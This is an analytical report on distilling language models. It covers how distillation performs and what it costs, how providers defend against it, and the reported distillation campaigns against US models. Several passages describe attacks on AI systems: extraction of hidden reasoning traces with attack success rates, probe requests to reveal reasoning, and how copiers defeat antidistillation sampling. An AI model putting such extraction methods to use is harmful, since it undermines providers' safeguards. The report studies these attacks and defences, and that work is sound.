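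*The Distillation Game* (2026) compares training a student model with and without its teacher's reasoning traces. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, and the teachers were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the student scored 0.76% before training, 3.43% after training on questions and final answers, and between 51.75% and 54.78% after training on traces. A score below 1% on such problems probably means the student was not presenting its answers in the expected form, so part of the gain may come from learning the format. On the harder MATH benchmark, training on final answers alone raised the score from 1.01% to 11.25%, and training on traces raised it to between 12.09% and 16.33%. Summaries of the reasoning, which some providers now return, also helped, but less than full traces.

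The small gains on MATH suggest that training on traces is not enough if the student is weak. The models that learned well from traces in 2025 started out much stronger than the LLaMA models of 2023. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already solved 84% of MATH-500 before Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned it. Newer base models may also have had reasoning traces in their training data. To test for this, DeepSeek repeated its RL experiment on a 7B model released before the first reasoning models.

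The 2025 experiments also concentrated on mathematics and code, where software can score answers and developers can discard bad examples. This focus resembles the targeted training that had already worked for Gudibande and colleagues, so the two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the title *The False Promise* suggests. But checking answers can't fully explain the 2025 results, because only 53.6% of the 1,000 Gemini solutions were correct.

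No experiment described here varies these factors one at a time across both periods, so their relative importance is uncertain. The student's starting ability seems especially important because it also mattered in 2023.

### What the student loses

Distillation transfers factual knowledge less well than reasoning skill. DeepSeek's 32B student closed about 86% of the gap between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1 on AIME, but 58% on GPQA Diamond, which demands more scientific knowledge. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is only a rough baseline, because the two studies tested their models separately and DeepSeek may have started from a different version. The Llama 70B student beat the Qwen 32B student on GPQA Diamond but scored lower on AIME, which would make sense if larger models store more facts. Training on broad ChatGPT conversations lowered the LLaMA models' Natural Questions scores by 5 to 7 points.

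Students also improve more on what they practised than on related tasks. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) trained a student to choose between possible next steps in software projects. Its accuracy rose from 48.6% to 92.9% on the questions it had trained on, and from 42.7% to 62.4% on questions from tasks it had never seen. The gain on new tasks was less than half as large, which means much of the gain on the trained questions was memorisation.

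In *Interaction Scaling*, Li and Shi (2026) fine-tuned an 8B student model on 37 examples of a larger teacher model building and revising code, slides and web pages. They then tested both models on 44 tasks of a different kind. The teacher succeeded on 20, and the student succeeded on 9 in one run and 11 in another, or about half as many. Li and Shi also report that the student reached 70% of the teacher's level with two tries per task, but the teacher had only one. With so few examples and tasks, these ratios are a rough indication at best. They also don't show how many of the tasks the 8B model could have done before training.

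Larger experiments also show partial transfer. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), student models with 4 and 9 billion parameters could consult a stronger model while training on long tasks. Their unaided scores on two outside coding benchmarks rose by 4.4 to 9.9 points.

Training for one ability can damage others. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReAD*, distilled a 70B Llama model into an 8B one, aiming at one of eight abilities at a time: general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, tool use, long texts, following detailed instructions, and use of several languages. After each run they tested all eight and recorded

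*T*ᵢⱼ(*B*) = score on ability *j* after training for ability *i* with *B* tokens − score on ability *j* before training

A negative *T*ᵢⱼ means that training the student on *i* made it worse at *j*. As the budget grew, the average harm to the other abilities increased, while the target ability improved by less. It gained more between 20 million and 80 million tokens than between 80 million and 150 million, even though the later step added more tokens. Someone who wants a general assistant has to balance these effects, but someone who wants a single skill may not care about the harm to other abilities.

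### Adding ability or bringing it out

Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model gets nearly all its ability from pretraining, the long initial training on a huge body of text, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use that ability. Their results fit this quite well. Training on six thousand invented trivia questions raised the larger student's score on the Natural Questions test from 20 to 27, though those questions can't have contained many of the facts tested. Most likely, the student already had many of the answers and learned to state them briefly. On this view, training a student to repeat facts it didn't learn in pretraining could do harm, because it would learn to guess confidently.

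The results of Muennighoff and colleagues support the same conclusion. A thousand worked solutions, nearly half of them wrong, can teach a model that already has the mathematical knowledge to work slowly and check its answers, but they can't add much to that knowledge.

There is also evidence that teachers supply something new. In DeepSeek's comparison, RL on the student's own attempts did far worse than distillation, whereas the two should perform about equally well if distillation only brought out what the student already had. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* includes a more direct test, in which students that learned from the stronger model's help scored 59.8 and a version that learned from its own verified successes scored 52.1. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) adds that a model can learn from its own successes only if it sometimes succeeds, and that a 4B model typically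 lacks the necessary competence on realistic web tasks.

The disagreement depends partly on what counts as ability the student already had. Suppose that before distillation, the student solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. It has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (1 − 0.98⁶⁴), so in one sense it already has the ability, but anyone using it would see it fail almost every time. If distillation raises the success rate to 60%, it has made a rare success common. But if the student would not have found the solution in a million attempts before distillation, then distillation has added an ability it lacked.

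A good test would therefore compare the distilled student with the best of many attempts by the base model. Muennighoff and colleagues ran a weaker version. They sampled 64 answers per question from the Qwen model before distillation and chose the most common one, which still scored below the student. But this method discards correct answers that the model gives only rarely, so the result is compatible with either view.

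Some 2026 experiments blur the distinction because they improve the student without changing its weights. In *D-Skill*, Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026) compared a teacher's attempts at a task with a student's, wrote up the differences as plain-language advice, and gave the student that advice to read while it worked. On spreadsheet tasks, a simulated household and chess puzzles, the advice closed 75% to 95% of the gap between the two. The student must already have been able to carry out the advice, since it had no further training, but the advice itself was new. *Artifact Distillation* (2026) reports a smaller gain. Notes written by Claude Opus 4.5 raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on four tasks from 0.730 to 0.800, and they helped most when they supplied a step the student was missing.

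Each view is probably right about part of the result. A modest number of examples can bring out skills that a strong base model uses unreliably, and larger numbers of good traces seem to add methods that the student would rarely find alone. Neither compensates well for knowledge that a weak student lacks, so a copier needs a strong base model as well as access to a strong teacher.

### Where distillation fits in current training

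In his 2026 account, Lambert disputes a claim that Chinese developers use the strongest US models as teachers during RL. He thinks distillation matters mainly before RL, during midtraining and then fine-tuning, when it gives a model its first reasoning patterns. He thinks it is most useful when a developer moves into an unfamiliar field and can use a leading model's answers as initial training data. He gives research-level physics as an example because US models are far ahead there.

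After that, the developer still generates and filters more data, fine-tunes again, and runs extensive RL. Lambert argues that distillation's share of final performance is falling because this later work contributes much more than it used to. He also expects open-weight models to become good enough teachers that developers will need closed ones less.

Lambert trains models, so his judgement is informed, but he gives no measurements of the shares. Distillation's share can also fall without distillation becoming less useful. If distillation adds 20 points and RL adds 10, distillation accounts for two-thirds of the improvement. If better RL later adds 40 points instead of 10, distillation's share drops to a third, although it still adds 20 points.

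The contributions of teacher traces and RL are hard to separate, because RL works better from a good starting point. DeepSeek's early attempts to run RL directly on 7B and 16B models produced no meaningful improvement on AIME. If RL succeeds only after training on a teacher's traces, then some of the gains from RL also depend on the teacher.

Researchers have also begun to use closed teachers in the RL stage. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* combines rewards for success with advice from a teacher whose weights and probabilities the student's developer cannot see. The student scored 59.8 with the full method, 55.4 when it simply imitated the responses it had produced with the teacher's help, and 47.5 without the distillation step. These students were small, and Lambert argues that consulting a frontier model throughout a much larger RL run may be too expensive.

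## What does copying cost, and can providers raise the price?

A developer who copies a model through an API needs the teacher's outputs, a training run on them, a base model, and whatever reinforcement learning and research the student still requires afterwards. The outputs and the training run are cheap by AI companies' standards, and an open-weight base model costs nothing to download. Most of the money goes to reinforcement learning and research, which copying only partly replaces.

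### The outputs and the training run

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI's use of computing power, puts the 800,000 samples behind DeepSeek's R1 students at around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. By the rule of thumb for training compute, fine-tuning a student with 32 billion parameters on them once takes

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

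Pretraining the same model on 18 trillion tokens takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4,500 times as much.

To convert FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide by the work one chip does in an hour and multiply by the rent:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The fine-tuning costs an estimated $900 to $4,300, and the pretraining $4 million to $19 million. These estimates use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for Nvidia's H800 chip, and assume that training achieves 15% to 35% of that peak and that the chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

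At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, four billion tokens of the teacher's output would cost $80,000. Actual prices differ between models and change often. Epoch AI guesses that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. At the same price, those tokens would cost $2 million.

| | 4 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
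|---|---|---|
| Teacher's outputs | $80,000 | $2 million |
| Fine-tuning a 32B student on them once | $900–4,300 | $23,000–108,000 |
| Pretraining the student, if no open-weight base will do | $4–19 million | $4–19 million |

On these figures, a million tokens cost $20 to buy and roughly $0.20 to $1.10 to train on. A provider that makes its outputs scarcer therefore affects the copier's costs for this stage much more than a change in chip prices would.

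For narrow tasks, a copier may need far fewer outputs. In *BRIDGE*, Le, Tran and Nguyen (2025) trained a mid-sized model on the teacher's answers to a small share of a set of medical, legal and financial questions, then used that model to teach students with under a billion parameters. They report that this produced better students than direct distillation, with a tenth of the teacher queries or fewer. However, they treat the copier's own computing as free, and their students are far from frontier models.

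### How much training compute a copier saves

The compute saving from distillation is the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance without a teacher model, divided by the compute needed with one. In April 2026, Epoch AI guessed that the saving is several-fold but probably less than tenfold for a model with broad abilities, and called the evidence patchy.

Part of that evidence comes from the R1 students, which scored far above what their pretraining compute would predict. Epoch AI reads their results as a saving of several times on GPQA Diamond and of multiple orders of magnitude on mathematics. Such a large difference between two tests suggests that neither gives the saving for general ability. (Epoch AI also says that these students learned from R1's full token probabilities, but DeepSeek describes training them on text.)

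Epoch AI therefore looked for models that do well across many tests. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size while training on one-sixth as many tokens, which at equal size means one-sixth the compute. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training recipe, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do noticeably worse on some other benchmarks, and OpenAI had full access to the larger models, unlike someone copying through an API.

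An Epoch AI essay adds four caveats. Smaller students learn less, and it would be surprising if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. Leading developers could keep their best models to themselves or offer them only to chosen customers. The copier also still has to run large-scale RL, as Lambert argues.

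A several-fold saving is still large enough to matter for regulation. A fivefold saving would bring a model that normally takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP down to 6 × 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. But that saving is probably too small to make up for the difference in resources between companies. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined.

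### Why cheap outputs do not make a cheap frontier model

The final training run, which produces the released model, is a small part of what a developer spends on computing. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs with total spending on R&D compute at three companies, using stock-market filings for the two Chinese companies.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Everything else |
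|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

"Everything else" includes experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. The shares are uncertain. A single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and leaving out its family of video models lowers the company's share to about 12%. The shares are also measured in dollars, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so experiments' share of the actual FLOP could be smaller.

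Buying 100 billion tokens at $20 per million would have added about 1.4% to MiniMax's R&D compute spending. The rest of the budget pays for learning things that a teacher's answers don't contain, such as which architecture to use, how to mix the training data and which experiments failed. A copier also needs staff and chips to process what it collects. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a February 2026 letter in which OpenAI told a US House committee that Chinese developers had moved on to multi-stage pipelines, which combine synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and a form of preference training.

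Access to a strong model can lower some of these costs too. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria and used the grades as the reward for reinforcement learning (RL). Anthropic also says that copiers collect material for tens of thousands of RL tasks. The copier still has to run the RL, but has less preparation to do.

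If followers can skip experiments by learning from the leaders, they should spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and they consider three companies too few to settle the question. Following also takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's innovations on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with them, and the rival would use those months to get further ahead.

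### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million for training V3, the model underneath R1, is the best-known evidence that a strong model can be cheap. The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) dispute that figure in a joint advisory, described in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. They accuse DeepSeek of using outputs from US models to help train V3 and R1, and argue that the $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of the data it obtained that way.

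The $5.6 million figure is believable as the cost of one training run, but not as the cost of developing the model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost $5 million to $22 million by Denain and Wu's formula. If DeepSeek divided its spending as the three companies above did, a $5.6 million final run would correspond to $25 million to $58 million of R&D compute, excluding salaries.

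In the agencies' objection, "true cost" could mean what DeepSeek would have paid for the outputs or what US companies spent building the teacher models. The cost of the outputs changes little, because even 100 billion tokens at $20 per million would add only $2 million. The cost of building the teachers is enormous, but DeepSeek didn't pay it, and neither would the next copier. It does weaken the claim that DeepSeek had found a way to create the same abilities from nothing for $5.6 million. The more of V3's ability came from US models, the weaker that claim is, but public evidence doesn't establish how much did.

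### What a defence has to achieve

On 20 November 2026 OpenAI published an account of its defences against distillation. The Chinese technology outlet behind 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports the goal as leaving copiers with less material, at a higher cost and more slowly. A simple formula covers the cost. If the provider charges *p* per million output tokens, the copier sees a share *v* of them, and a share *s* of what it sees arrives undamaged, then

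price per million usable tokens = *p* / (*v* × *s*)

Hiding reasoning traces lowers *v*. If a model writes 9,000 tokens of hidden reasoning for every 1,000 it shows, and the customer pays for all 10,000, then *v* is 10%. The price rises from $20 to $200 per million usable tokens, so 4 billion usable tokens cost $800,000. If the provider also blocks or spoils half of the answers, the same number of usable tokens costs $1.6 million.

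That might stop a university group, but it would not stop MiniMax, whose R&D compute bill was nearly ninety times as large. A defence against well-funded developers has to limit how much they can collect regardless of price, make what they collect less useful, or delay them.

### Hiding the reasoning

Reasoning traces are worth protecting because they teach a student model more than answers do, at least at first. In an internal study for *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI fine-tuned two copies of a pretrained student on a stronger model's work. One copy learned from what customers can see, which is final answers, summaries of the reasoning and tool use. The other had the exact reasoning traces. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student with exact traces usually did better after fine-tuning. After further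 training with reinforcement learning, it did better only when both students could use the most computation OpenAI tested for answering. With less computation, the student trained on visible material did better.

OpenAI concludes that protecting traces can limit the transfer of cyber abilities, but the results support a weaker claim. A copier that will train the student with RL anyway may lose little by having only summaries, unless it can let the student think for a long time. Those cases may matter most, since hard problems tend to need long reasoning.

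Hiding traces also works only if they stay hidden. In July 2026 independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They reported the weakness, and the same attacks later failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI has since tested its repairs with automated attackers that adapt to the model's responses:

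| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% succeeded | 0.2% succeeded |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% succeeded | 0.9% succeeded |

If each success yields one trace, a copier once needed about two attempts per trace and now needs about 500 when targeting earlier requests or 110 when targeting the current one. The copier would choose the easier target, so the number of attempts needed has risen about sixtyfold, and the 270-fold improvement in the first row overstates the protection. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and people with time and money may find attacks that its six attacking models did not.

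Honest customers cannot read the reasoning either, which makes it harder to check how the model reached an answer. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that GPT-6.2 models tie hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a developer's software changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed. Older models also cannot read newer models' reasoning. These repairs may worsen results for developers who trim long conversations to save money or switch models partway through a task.

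### Finding copiers and checking identities

A single request from a copier can look ordinary, so providers search for patterns across many accounts. Anthropic's February post describes classifiers that look for distillation in API traffic and tools that detect accounts acting together. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other AI developers and cloud companies, and it acknowledges that when accounts are banned one at a time, new ones replace them. OpenAI now removes whole networks, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the company acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

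The strongest claim of success comes from Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). In October the company said that, on early evidence, new methods had cut the data copiers harvest by around 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* specifies that this reduction was in the number of reasoning tokens extracted. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction could be smaller.

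Even an accurate figure would not show how much worse the students become. Suppose a copier had been collecting 100 billion useful tokens. A 90% cut would leave 10 billion, more than twice what DeepSeek used for the R1 students. A 99% cut would leave 1 billion, far more than were in the 1,000 examples that greatly improved a strong Qwen model. The loss would hurt a developer who wants to cover many tasks, but might hardly affect one who wants a single skill.

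Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its classifier below 0.1%, but if copying is rare, many of the requests it flags could still come from honest customers. Suppose that one request in a thousand comes from a copier, that the classifier catches every one, and that the false-positive rate applies to requests. Out of a million requests, it would flag 1,000 from copiers and up to 999 from honest customers, so nearly half of the flags could be wrong. Mistakes can have serious consequences, since the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries among the measures against persistent abusers.

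Identity checks make replacement accounts more expensive. The three US agencies recommend stronger verification and closer monitoring of individual subscriptions that generate as much traffic as a large company. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people most often exploited those routes to open fraudulent accounts. Much of the burden of extra checks therefore falls on real students, security researchers and small firms. A business that runs automated software day and night may also produce logs that look like those of someone copying the model. The provider loses money too, and Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue.

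Neither account monitoring nor identity checks can prevent a legitimate customer from selling saved conversations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have been buying such logs. Providers don't see these sales, though a model probably learns less per token from the logs than from answers collected to order, because the buyer can't choose the prompts.

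Providers also have to distinguish unauthorised distillation from permitted distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI and some other companies sell tools that let business customers train their own versions of a model. A defence that made every answer useless for training would ruin those tools.

### Giving suspects worse answers

A provider can send a suspected copier less useful answers instead of blocking it. The US agencies suggest varying the answers, limiting the depth of reasoning, presenting correct information by different routes, and moving suspects to a weaker model without telling them. Once the provider has confirmed distillation, the agencies say it can also alter the answers without telling the copier. Secrecy increases the damage, because a copier who doesn't notice the change may train on the bad data.

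It also means that a wrongly suspected customer gets worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic has tried both an open and a quieter approach. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the Claude Fable 5 launch, when the company's classifiers flag a request as distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user gets a notice. Anthropic described another safeguard, for requests related to developing frontier language models, in the model's system card, a long technical document, but left it out of the launch post. After a backlash over silent downgrading, the company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune.

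Secret changes can make safety tests less reliable. An outside evaluator sends many similar and difficult prompts, much as a copier does. If the provider secretly substitutes a weaker model, the evaluator will underestimate what the real one can do. The agencies therefore advise providers to tell safety researchers and third-party evaluators when they change a model's behaviour.

Providers can also add noise to every answer. The agencies mention differential privacy, a mathematical method for adding controlled noise so that outputs reveal less about what produced them. They acknowledge that strong versions make the model less accurate. Because the noise is in every answer, this affects every customer.

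### Antidistillation sampling

Yash Savani and colleagues proposed a more selective kind of noise in 2025, called antidistillation sampling. The aim is to choose words that serve a reader almost as well but harm a student that trains on them. If the model would normally write token *v* with probability *p*ᵥ, the defence changes this to

*p*′ᵥ ∝ *p*ᵥ × exp(λΔᵥ)

where Δᵥ estimates how much training on the token would harm a student, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The provider doesn't have the copier's student, so it estimates Δᵥ with a stand-in. It shifts the stand-in's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at some task, and checks which tokens become more likely. Training on those tokens would tend to push a student in the same harmful direction.

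Suppose the model would choose between two words with probabilities of 70% and 30%. If λΔ is 0 for the likely word and 1 for the unlikely one, the unlikely word's weight rises from 0.30 to 0.30 × 2.72 = 0.82, and its probability becomes 0.82 / (0.70 + 0.82), or 54%. Choosing unlikely words more often makes the text stranger and sometimes wrong. Libon and colleagues report that in the original tests, on school arithmetic problems, the student lost about 40% of its accuracy and the teacher lost about 20%.

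Those tests assumed a copier who asks each question once and trains on the answer. Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether such a defence works without stating the copier's resources. They separate the query budget, the total number of requests, from the data budget, the number of different prompts the copier has. Good new prompts are expensive to write, while repeating an old one takes only another request. They also specify which features the API offers. They repeated the tests with stronger copiers, keeping the data budget at 5,231 problems and using settings where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy.

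| Copier's resources | Effect on the student |
|---|---|
| One query per problem, no processing (original tests) | At stronger settings, scores below its level before distillation |
| One query per problem, simple clean-up of the text | Scores above that level at every setting |
| At least two queries per problem on average, with clean-up | Almost fully recovers at the three mildest settings |
| As many queries as an honest user would need for right answers, with clean-up | Almost fully recovers at stronger settings |
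| Several queries per problem, clean-up and one additional API feature | Almost fully recovers at every setting |

"Recovers" here means the student does about as well as one trained on the undefended teacher. Some providers offer the additional feature in the last row, but Anthropic has removed it from recent models.

Doubling the number of queries a copier needs would raise the bill in the earlier example from $80,000 for 4 billion tokens to $160,000, and every honest customer would get a less accurate model. It is also hard to make the defence hurt copiers more than customers. If it lowers the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 70% and each try is independent, an honest user who can recognise a right answer needs 1.4 tries on average instead of 1.1. A copier can retry just as often and keep the right answers.

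Libon and colleagues tested only one defence, with a 7B teacher, a 3B student and problems whose answers a program can check. Without checkable answers, the copier would have more trouble discarding bad data, but it would also be harder for honest users to notice bad answers. Libon and colleagues also cite concurrent work that likewise found other defences of this type much weaker against a copier who adapts.

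### Keeping the strongest models for selected customers

A provider can avoid most of these problems by selling its best model only to approved customers. Copiers who can't get access can't collect the model's answers, however much they spend. Approved customers get undamaged output, but everyone else has no access, including small companies, academics and many of the people who might use the model to find and fix security flaws.

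Partial restrictions are less reliable. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, but it says Chinese developers have obtained large numbers of answers through resellers. Selling only to a short list of known organisations is much easier to police than excluding a whole country, although one careless or dishonest customer could still pass answers on. The provider also has to secure every route to the model. After the July attacks, OpenAI still had to bring the versions hosted by partner companies up to the standard of its own products.

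Restricting access mainly delays copying. Suppose a developer gives a new model to selected customers for six months before general release, and copiers then need three months to collect answers and train a student model. The copiers lag by nine months instead of three, provided that nobody leaks the answers and no rival sells a comparable model sooner.

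## What do the reported campaigns against commercial models show?

US AI companies and government agencies accuse several Chinese developers of collecting American models' answers on a huge scale. The evidence that the collection happened is fairly good, although most of it comes from the US companies. How much the answers improved the Chinese models is much less clear, because nobody has published a comparison between one of those models and a version trained without those answers.

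### Who accuses whom

In February 2026 OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. In the same month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. (An exchange is one prompt and the model's answer.)

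The White House took up the accusation in April, when its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, described coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, in a memorandum quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued their joint advisory against US models' alleged copiers, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that distillation forms the core of these companies' AI development, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

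Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) added much larger counts. The table combines them with the February figures, and its last column shows each total as a daily average.

| Company | Period | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | 150,000 | – |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | – |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | 13 million | – |
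| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |

All of these numbers come from Anthropic, and no outside body has verified them. Anthropic also says SenseTime bought records of Claude conversations from data vendors and MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company, but it gives no counts for either. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

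OpenAI made a separate accusation at the end of September. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, beginning in the first week of July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Activity peaked on 24 and 25 July with 16,000 requests, and Tom's Hardware reports that more than 4,000 users sent them. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign.

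### How good is the evidence of copying?

Anthropic gives fairly specific reasons for its attributions. It says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, matched data attached to other requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with its published product plans. It also says that in some cases other companies saw the same activity on their own platforms. If this is accurate, an innocent explanation is hard to think of. But Anthropic describes the evidence without reproducing it, so outsiders have to take its word.

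Traffic is stronger evidence in some cases than in others. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts, or more than 800 per account. Few individuals use a chatbot that much. Moonshot allegedly sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Each of those accounts would have looked like an ordinary customer, so the accusation depends entirely on whether Anthropic linked them correctly.

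OpenAI's attribution is weaker. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence of Moonshot's involvement. OpenAI was also unsure whether all the operators belonged to one group, and did not disclose how many of the 4,000 users were linked to Moonshot.

Chinese publications provide evidence that does not depend on US companies. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, shows from this review that distillation from US models has spread from research into ordinary industrial use. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another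 OpenAI model, and built 10,750 training examples for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to write and refine training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

These papers are strong evidence that Chinese developers train on US models' answers. But they describe modest projects that researchers were willing to publish, and most of the teacher models were old by 2026. The papers don't confirm the reported use of fraudulent accounts or show what went into the companies' flagship models.

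The reports also don't establish theft. Distillation is legal, as The Straits Times points out, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. Anthropic alleges that accounts were opened with stolen cards or false names, which would be more serious than breaking those restrictions.

### Why exchange counts don't measure capability

The agencies infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' work. That inference depends on a strong link between the number of exchanges and the ability gained, which there are several reasons to doubt.

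An exchange can be almost any length. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 151 billion tokens if they averaged 1,000 tokens each, or 1.5 trillion if they averaged 10,000, the length Epoch AI assumed for MiniMax.

Many exchanges also produced no new answers from the teacher model to train on. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Z.AI during ten days in June, and says Z.AI used most of them to clean up data it had already collected. In other cases Claude graded answers or helped write software. One developer sent over 12,000 test requests to find out which would reveal Claude's reasoning, and most failed. OpenAI likewise describes the requests it counted as "not necessarily successful".

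Some of the traffic was primarily for serving customers, not for training. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges. If this is true, anyone who tested Kimi, Moonshot's family of models, through the company's service at that time may have been testing Claude. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing downloaded copies of Moonshot's open-weight models.

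Even an exact count of usable tokens would be a poor guide to how much a developer gained, because the choice of examples can matter more than their number, as Muennighoff and colleagues found. A developer that already has good training data may also gain little from millions more examples.

A better measure would come from training the same base model twice, once with the collected answers and once with the best available substitute, such as answers from the developer's own model or an open-weight one:

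gain from the answers = score with them − score with the substitute

Suppose a base model scores 60 on a coding test, 72 after training on Claude's answers, and 69 after training on an open-weight model's answers instead. Training on Claude's answers adds 12 points to the base model's score, but only 3 of them depend on using Claude rather than the open-weight model as the teacher. Both trained versions should also go through the same reinforcement learning before the test, since that stage can change which one scores higher, as it did in OpenAI's study.

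Only the Chinese developers have the data to run this comparison on their own models, and they have little reason to publish it. Outsiders could approximate it by taking an open base model from before an alleged campaign and training it on similar answers. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no scores and does not describe the student model or the comparison. The result may well be right, but it concerns what a developer could gain, and Alibaba's actual gain also depends on how good Qwen already was.

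The developers' behaviour is some evidence that they value the answers. According to Anthropic, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second set of accounts as soon as Anthropic banned the first, and MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Still, the answers are cheap enough that even a fairly small improvement in their models could justify collecting them.

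### The dates in the DeepSeek accusation

The advisory has a more basic problem with its dates. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek collected data from twelve US models to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed.

| US model on the agencies' list | Release | Available before R1? | Available by mid-2025? |
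|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
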